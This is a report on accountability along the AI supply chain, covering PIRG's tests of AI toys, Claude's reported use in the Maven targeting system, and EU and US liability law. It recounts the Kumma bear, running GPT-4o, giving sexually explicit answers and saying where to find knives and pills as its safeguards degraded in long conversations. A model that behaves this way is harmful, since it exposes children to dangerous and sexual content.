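Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a microphone and speaker inside. FoloToy, a company based in Singapore, connected it to commercial language models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the default. For Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested Kumma and two other talking toys. These are the main results on unsuitable content:

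| Toy | Dangerous household objects | Mature topics, short conversations | Mature topics, 10 minutes to an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok | Refused most questions, but said where to find plastic bags | Usually changed the subject | Kept to clear limits |
| Miko 3 | Refused most questions, but said where to find plastic bags and matches | Usually referred the user to an adult | Remembered too little for a long conversation |
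| Kumma | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Gave some information, then changed the subject | Discussed sexual topics in detail |

In the long conversations, the researchers raised a sexual topic and Kumma, running GPT-4o, gave increasingly explicit answers and introduced practices that nobody had mentioned. Kumma also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, but only when the researchers had switched it to a Mistral model. News reports sometimes confused the two models. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, attributes the advice on finding knives and pills to Mistral's model, while Murray and colleagues recorded it in the default setting.

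The comparison suggests that a toy's design matters as well as its model. Curio's toy also appeared to rely partly on OpenAI, but it stayed within its limits much better. Miko 3 mostly treated each request as a new conversation, which made it less engaging but prevented a topic from building up over time. The exact models those two toys used are unclear, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the model from those of the added safeguards.

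OpenAI had described the underlying weakness three months earlier, in August 2025, when it said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade in long ones. A toymaker that tested Kumma only with brief questions could therefore have seen mostly acceptable answers and overestimated how well the bear would behave during an hour of play.

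Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards did not degrade. If every reply had the same 0.5% chance of being unsuitable, a test of ten replies would have a 5% chance of revealing a problem, while a conversation of 100 replies would have a 39% chance of containing one. Kumma's answers became steadily more explicit, which suggests that its safeguards also degraded. But PIRG published examples and did not count how many conversations went wrong.

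The testers were adults, and they acknowledged that a child would be unlikely to ask some of their questions. The tests show what Kumma could say, but do not show that any child heard it. The results are still important for parents because FoloToy gave no age range for the toy and did not claim on its website to have strong safeguards.

Each company left part of the work to the other. OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but let other companies build products for that age group on its models. When PIRG asked about this, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require developers to keep minors safe, and said it offered tools for detecting harmful content. According to Futurism, FoloToy told PIRG that it had developed its own filters instead of using OpenAI's.

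FoloToy probably overestimated how well GPT-4o and its own filters would work together, though it has not published any pre-launch tests. OpenAI knew that long conversations were a problem and may have overestimated how well its customers would deal with it. Perhaps neither company made a careful estimate. None of the evidence points to underestimation.

Within days of PIRG's report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025). FoloToy said it was suspending all sales while it did a safety audit. But a check of the company's website found the bear still available at the usual price, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*.

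Later in November 2025, FoloToy announced that sales had resumed after what it called a full week of review and testing. Its customer portal now offered two versions of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI seemed to have restored FoloToy's access, but neither company answered Landymore's request to confirm this. Gizmodo found that FoloToy's website still listed GPT-4o as the model in its toys, which made it hard for buyers to know which model they would get.

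FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* presents the pause in sales as the company's own choice and does not mention OpenAI's suspension. The company says it tightened its content rules and now enforces them through a system that users can't modify. PIRG tested Kumma again and found it "better behaved". According to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, the bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed the sexual topics from the first test.

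This is reasonable evidence that the changes helped. It doesn't show which change was responsible, because FoloToy revised its safeguards and added newer models at about the same time. The speed of the repair suggests that FoloToy could have avoided much of the problem before launch.

PIRG later examined how easily another developer could do the same thing. According to Futurism, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked PIRG no substantive questions when it signed up for access to their models, and only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. Asking about minors at sign-up could prompt an honest developer to think about child safety, and the provider would learn which customers to watch, though the question would not stop a dishonest developer.

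In January 2026, more than 100 organisations and individuals asked toymakers to publish their answers to a US Senate inquiry, according to Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026). They complained in their letter that buyers receive limited information about how AI toys work.

Testers were still finding similar faults a year after the first report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes PIRG's tests of seven AI toys in November 2026. Two of them, GoLabs' AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable as conversations continued. The panda also listed ten places to look for knives. PIRG had already criticised Alilo's toy in December 2025, so the publicity around Kumma did not lead every toymaker to fix the problem.

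### Claude in the Maven system

Maven is software that helps the US military identify and select targets. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, supplies Maven, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude in early 2026. This made Anthropic the upstream provider, Palantir the downstream developer and the Pentagon the deployer.

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over how the military could use Claude. In a public statement on February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said leading AI models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude that use and mass surveillance of Americans, but it accepted many other military uses.

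The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but also said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon and Anthropic therefore openly disagreed about who should set the limits, but it is less clear whether they disagreed about how reliable Claude was. A customer can agree that a model is unfit for a task and still object to the supplier prohibiting that use in the contract.

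The United States and Israel went to war with Iran two days later. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by November 26, 2026.

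Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the one on Minab, The Next Web reported that month. If Anthropic's chief executive could not find out whether Claude had contributed to a strike that killed many children, the use was well beyond the company's accountability horizon.

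Classifying the error would require knowing whether Claude processed any information about the school, whether Maven recommended the target, and whether the people who approved the strike relied on either. None of this has been established. Outdated intelligence could have misled those people without any AI. It could also have caused a model that worked exactly as intended to produce a wrong output, just as an old medication list can put the wrong dose in a clinic note.

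If the reports of excessive reliance are right, officials overestimated the targeting process as a whole. They may have had a fair idea of what Claude could do but trusted the data too much. If any of the warnings they ignored came from the software, they also underestimated it when it was right, but the public evidence does not show where the warnings came from.

The exclusion Anthropic wanted would not have covered the strike if, as Amodei said, a human made the final decision. But human approval protects people only if the approver has the time and information to catch a mistake. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that figure does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people may have worked in parallel and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before. We would learn more about the cause from the length of that review and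 the age of the information the reviewer had than from the fact that a human approved the strike.

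## Who answers for a misjudgement: law, contracts and rulings

Most people would hold a firm responsible for harm it could have foreseen and prevented. The legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, whom Reed and colleagues cite, set a stricter condition, which is that the responsible party must have knowledge and control at the same time. In the AI value chain, one firm often has the knowledge and another has the control. For example, the provider may know that its model drops a "no" from long transcripts, but the hospital controls how long the consultations run.

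Reed and colleagues compared UK and EU rules on online platforms, data protection, financial services and AI, and found that most of the duties fall on the organisation that uses the AI. That organisation can ask its suppliers what they know, but it has to know what to ask for, and the suppliers may refuse, citing confidentiality. The rules can also reward ignorance, because a hospital that never counts wrong doses can plausibly claim it didn't know about them, whereas counting them creates evidence that it did. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research, though the conclusion that regulators should reach further up the supply chain hardly favours the company.

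How much an honest misjudgement matters depends on the kind of law. In a negligence case, the court considers whether a reasonably careful firm would have foreseen the harm, so a firm that overestimated its product may escape liability if it tested properly. Product liability is usually strict, so the maker of a defective product pays even if it was careful. A contract can also move the cost from one firm to another, whatever either believed.

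### What the EU requires of model providers

The EU's AI Act sets out in unusual detail what the firms in a value chain owe one another. It calls the firm that supplies a general-purpose model the model's *provider*, and a firm that builds an AI system around a model a *downstream provider*. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that the second term covers firms whether they build on their own models or somebody else's.

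The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts CVs and software that scores loan applicants. Whether a clinical note-taking app is high-risk depends largely on whether it counts as a medical device.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. These are the current dates, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026:

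| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of *harmonised standards*, official technical standards that a firm can follow to prove compliance. By October 2026, only one had appeared for AI, covering quality management. So in December 2026, a model provider already owes documentation to a company building a hiring tool, but the company does not yet have to prove that the tool meets the high-risk requirements.

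According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documents that providers give builders must offer a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable builders to meet their own legal duties. The minimum contents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, number of parameters and maximum input size, and the type and origin of its training data. They do not include test results or error rates. Providers must record their evaluation results, but only regulators have a right to see that record.

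A note-taking company could therefore learn how many parameters a model has but not how often it leaves out a "no". The company could argue that documents that omit a known fault don't provide a good understanding of the model's limitations. That seems right, but the provider could reply that it supplied everything on the list and that the duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets.

Providers of free and open-source models don't owe builders even this much, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A builder that chooses a small open model to save money may be entitled to less information from the provider, though it may also be freer to examine the model.

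Providers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to keeping their documentation up to date and giving builders the relevant parts. Punzi and colleagues find that the code's standard form has space for known limitations but mostly keeps the Act's division between what regulators see and what builders see. A provider that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way.

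### Becoming a provider without training a model

A firm can take on a provider's duties for an AI system that somebody else built. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when a firm puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An HR department that bought a general chatbot to write emails and then starts using it to rank job applicants would probably become the legal provider of a high-risk system. The department may not realise this, or know how to test the system it is now responsible for.

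The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new one. The 2026 amendments say this help includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a warning about the missing "no". But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of service could be enough to do that.

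Another paragraph of Article 25 requires firms that build high-risk systems from parts to agree in writing with each supplier what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give, so that the builder can comply with the Act. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported during the negotiations that lawmakers planned to extend the duty to cooperate to general-purpose model providers, and the amended paragraph now mentions AI models by name. The paragraph doesn't specify what the agreement must contain. The EU's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but according to Punzi and colleagues it had not yet done so.

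Under Commission guidelines, a firm becomes the provider of a new model when its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. This is separate from becoming the provider of a system. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the new model's provider must document its modification, and also meet the stricter duties for systemic risk if the original model carried them.

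Very few downstream developers will reach that threshold. If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much computation as the original training, which here would be less than 3 × 10²³ operations, or 3% of the threshold. A firm that can't find out how much computation the original training took can instead use fixed thresholds, which Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

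The threshold spares small firms obligations they could hardly meet, but computation is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Fine-tuning far below the threshold can weaken a model's refusals, and no one then has to produce new documentation.

### A hiring tool and the facts its builder lacks

Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to determine what the builder of a hiring tool would have to prove. In their example, the builder rents a language model and doesn't fine-tune it. The model reads CVs and job descriptions, scores each applicant and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. The researchers divided the relevant parts of the Act into 94 requirements and wrote 488 questions to help a builder gather evidence. Answering them all, at an hour each, would take one person about twelve weeks.

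The table gives some of their examples for the scoring step:

| What the builder must show | Evidence it can produce itself | Evidence that depends on the provider or an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups the scores might treat unfairly | Scores for invented applicants who differ in one respect | Results of the provider's own bias tests |
| Which facts in a CV affect the score | Scores before and after removing each fact | Analysis of the model's internal workings |
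| How recruiters can understand a score | Explanations based on the tool's inputs and outputs | Methods that trace a score through the model |
| What happens if the model changes | Version records, and alarms for unusual scores | Tests on a copy of the model that the builder controls |

The builder is legally responsible for the whole tool but can't obtain a detailed account of how the provider trained the model or why it made its main design choices, because the Act reserves that information for regulators. The lack of this information also affects the employer, which has to supervise the tool, and the applicants, who will have a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on it. The model can give a plausible reason for an applicant's low score, but as Reed and colleagues note, such an explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

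Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested their questions in working companies, and the bank's teams had reason to want more disclosure because they buy models. The missing facts also matter more for some purposes than others. Without knowing anything about the training, a builder can run 2,000 test CVs through the finished tool, swap the names and count how often the ranking changes, but it cannot tell whether those CVs were in the training data or which parts of a large model cause any bias the test reveals.

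### The case for telling builders less

There are good reasons not to make providers disclose everything they know. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that source code, model weights and internal documents may be trade secrets, and that suppliers may regard even performance figures as commercially sensitive. Information about security weaknesses could help attackers. A supplier with thousands of customers could also receive many vague requests, which would delay its answers to the important ones.

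If the duties are too heavy or too uncertain, suppliers may refuse to let anyone use their products in high-risk systems. Schnurr considers this particularly harmful because AI could do a lot of good in high-risk fields such as medicine. The note-taking company would then have to use a worse model, or none.

These objections are much stronger for some kinds of information than for others. Disclosing model weights would let a competitor copy the product, and disclosing how to get round a safety filter would help an attacker. A warning that the model drops negations in forty-minute transcripts would do neither. The provider might lose a few sales, but it is hard to see why the law should protect those.

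Schnurr proposes that suppliers disclose information according to how sensitive it is. They would publish general facts, share performance results with customers under confidentiality agreements, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. They would have to send some information unprompted, such as notice of an update, because customers can't ask about a change they haven't heard of. Showing information only to a regulator would need further guidance, because under the Act as written the supplier owes its duty to the builder.

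The proposal is less helpful for long supply chains. Schnurr would require only suppliers with a direct contract with the builder about the high-risk system to share information. If the builder rents a model through a cloud company, the cloud company would have to get the information from the model's maker under its own contract, a step the Act barely covers. An AI agent might also consult a web service that no one chose in advance, so no written agreement could be in place.

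This limit keeps the duty from extending to every website an agent might visit. It also makes the accountability horizon a legal boundary, so the firms furthest from the builder have the least duty to inform it. The think tank CERRE published the paper with support or input from several members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Large technology firms have an interest in light duties, but they also buy components from others.

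### Liability for defective software in the EU

The AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm and doesn't give an injured patient a right to compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, does more for such a patient. It covers products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online.

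The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A note-taking company's sincere belief that its doses were 99% right would therefore not help its defence.

The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. If the note-taking company and the model's provider are both liable, a patient harmed by a wrong dose could therefore claim the full amount from either and leave them to settle their shares. The provider has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product or in the builder's instructions. In the earlier example, the company told the model to keep notes short and the model dropped qualifiers. Each firm could blame the other, but the patient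 would not have to find out which was right.

The directive also lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets, once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely. These rules weaken but don't remove the advantage of ignorance that Reed and colleagues describe. If the software firm has deleted the recording of a consultation, as Nabla did, a patient may struggle to show even that the note was wrong.

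The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. Workado's subscribers could not have used it to recover their wasted fees, and an applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring tool would have to rely on other laws. Free software developed outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

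EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a patient generally can't sue a private company under the directive alone. So for a while, two patients harmed by the same app could have different rights depending on the country. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, which don't mention software.

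### Can a company blame its chatbot?

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It said that a customer could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, and a page the chatbot linked to gave the correct rule. Air Canada refused to give Moffatt the refund.

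In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

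The Air Canada chatbot case is famous for its reasoning, but it is a small-claims decision that binds no other court. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The tribunal also had no reason to consider whether the airline could recover the money from whoever supplied the software.

Other authorities have also held organisations responsible for the automated systems they use. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority defended a scoring system that had marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected of fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for using its results. Two weeks after the Air Canada decision, a court in Kiel, Germany, ruled against the operator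 of a business-information website that had wrongly reported that a company was about to be struck off for lack of assets. The operator blamed an automated process, but the court held the operator responsible because it had chosen to publish that way.

A firm that builds a product may have to answer for it directly, along with the customer that uses it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant who had been turned down for more than 100 jobs sued Workday, whose software the employers used. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The judge was deciding who could be sued, and did not find that the software discriminated.

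Warnings worked better for an upstream provider in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong and the journalist had not believed the claim. Moffatt had much better reason to believe an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares. When a downstream developer puts a general model behind a company's name, users have more reason to believe its answers than if they came from a general chatbot, and a disclaimer in small print may not change that.

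### What the contracts shift

These rulings determine who pays the injured person, but contracts often determine who bears the cost in the end. In their standard business terms in 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised that the model's output would be accurate. Both generally capped each side's liability at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Both offered an *indemnity*, a promise to cover certain claims, but mainly for copyright and other intellectual property. Anthropic's terms also made customers responsible for judging whether the output suited their purpose and whether a person should review it.

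If the note-taking company pays its provider $60,000 a year and has to pay a hospital $2 million over wrong doses, it could recover at most $60,000 under such a cap, or 3% of its loss. The copyright indemnity would not help. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but most small firms have to accept the standard ones. In the EU, neither the note-taking company nor its provider could use a contract to avoid paying an injured patient under the new directive, though they could agree how to divide the cost between themselves.

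A provider that charges a fraction of a cent per answer can't insure every decision people base on those answers, and without a liability cap its prices would rise for everyone, including people who use it for low-stakes tasks. But the cap also leaves the provider with little financial reason to warn a small customer about a fault. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a firm does less safety work when it receives less of the benefit.

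Providers also restrict how customers may use their models, for example by requiring human review of medical or hiring decisions. A careful developer can roughly infer from these rules where the provider doubts the model, but not what is wrong with it. The rules can also serve mainly to assign blame, as OpenAI's policy on minors did when PIRG asked about AI toys.

Regulators can strengthen a customer's bargaining position. UK financial rules require firms that outsource important work to make sure the supplier reports developments that could seriously affect its performance, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data. Reed and colleagues report that these rules led outsourcing companies to offer special terms for financial firms, but expect AI providers to resist making similar promises about autonomous agents, whose mistakes are much harder to predict.

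### American laws on frontier developers

Several US states regulate the companies that train the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest of them to publish safety frameworks and all of them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and will add annual independent audits from 2028.

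These laws mainly address catastrophic harm. They don't require a provider to tell the note-taking company how often its model gets doses wrong, or the company to test its app. For ordinary mistakes, American downstream developers answer under older laws on negligence, discrimination and consumer protection, including the consumer protection law the FTC used against Workado.

### When every part passes and the whole fails

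Liability is simplest when one firm clearly made the mistake. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) examines why this is rare in hiring. One vendor may supply the software that reads CVs, another the software that ranks them, and the employer sets the score an applicant needs. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, selection may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. A hiring system can fail this test even when each of its parts passes.

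An invented example shows how:

| Step | Group A continues | Group B continues | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reads the CV correctly | 98% | 92% | 0.94 |
| Ranking software recommends the applicant | 50% | 44% | 0.88 |
| Applicant reaches the employer's minimum score | 60% | 56% | 0.93 |
| All three steps | 29.4% | 22.7% | 0.77 |

Each firm could truthfully report that its own part met the standard. Each would probably overestimate how fair the complete system was, and a rejected applicant would have trouble showing which firm caused the rejection. Looking for a single cause may not make sense, because improving any of the three steps enough would bring the total above 0.8.

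An employer that knows which groups its applicants belong to can calculate the last row from its own records without inspecting any software. Sharma and Molamohammadi therefore go too far in arguing that no party can see enough to audit the whole system, even if all of them cooperate. But the employer often doesn't know its applicants' groups, because job platforms may hold that information and have no duty to share it. It also can't work out the rows above without help from its vendors, so it may know that the system is unfair without knowing what to change.

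New York City's law on automated hiring tools, in effect since July 2023, shows what can happen when the duties fall on one party. Employers must have their tools audited for bias every year and publish a summary, while vendors have no duties and can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite a study in which only 5% of employers had posted an audit, though some of the rest may not have used a tool the law covers. Another study looked at 116 published audits and found missing demographic data and unclear methods. The law also doesn't specify whether "the tool" means one component or the entire system, or whether an update requires a new audit.

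Their paper reviews laws and other people's research. It explains convincingly how a chain of acceptable parts could produce an unfair result, but it doesn't measure how often this happens, so it can't show whether this is a common cause of discrimination.

### Which remedy reduces which error

Most proposals for reform would require more disclosure upstream, more testing downstream or more sharing of liability. They address different mistakes:

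| Proposal | Error it would mainly reduce | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers disclose more | Overestimation because of faults the provider already knows about | Faults that appear only when firms combine parts | Lost secrets, possible misuse, and providers that forbid high-risk uses |
| Builders test more | Overestimation of the finished product | Abilities that nobody tried to elicit | Expensive tests for small firms |
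| Firms share liability | Overestimation through carelessness | Harm that nobody notices | Insurance, lawsuits and useful products that never appear |

Disclosure saves money because the provider has to investigate a fault only once. If it costs the provider $200,000 to establish how a model handles long transcripts, and 1,000 customers need to know, the provider spends $200 per customer. If each customer had to spend $20,000 to find out alone, they would spend $20 million in total. But the note-taking company still has to count wrong doses in its finished app, because nobody upstream can do that for it.

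Disclosure is also the only one of the three that directly helps with underestimation. A provider that publishes which tools and settings produced its best results gives customers a reason to try them before rejecting the model. Annex XII requires providers to describe the technical means for integrating a model, but the description need not include the set-up that gets the best results from the model.

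Disclosure and testing are unlikely to improve much if the firms that neglect them pay nothing. Shared liability would give providers and builders a reason to improve both. It works best if a firm can reduce its share by showing that it warned its customers or tested its product, because otherwise, as Reed and colleagues describe, the firm has an incentive not to look for problems.

Regulators can also supervise suppliers directly. The UK finance ministry can designate a firm as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system, and the firm must then carry out regular self-assessments and exercises. Reed and colleagues expect the main AI providers to become candidates. This regime is designed for breakdowns that affect many banks at once, and would do less about a model that runs without interruption but is wrong 5% of the time. If every country and industry set up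 its own version, providers would face conflicting demands.

All these remedies push firms towards caution, because a patient harmed by a wrong dose can sue, while nobody is likely to sue a hospital for rejecting a good tool. More liability could therefore make developers less likely to overestimate models but more likely to underestimate them. That trade-off is probably good where a mistake does far more harm than an extra check would, as with drug doses, but it is worse for a tool that suggests clearer wording.

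Reed and colleagues suggest a standard that could limit the excess, which is that an AI system should do at least as well as a person in the same situation. The UK already applies this idea to self-driving vehicles, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the clinic, a company that makes a note-taking app would be exposed to liability only if the app made more dosing errors than doctors do. Applying the standard would first require counting the errors in notes that doctors write themselves.
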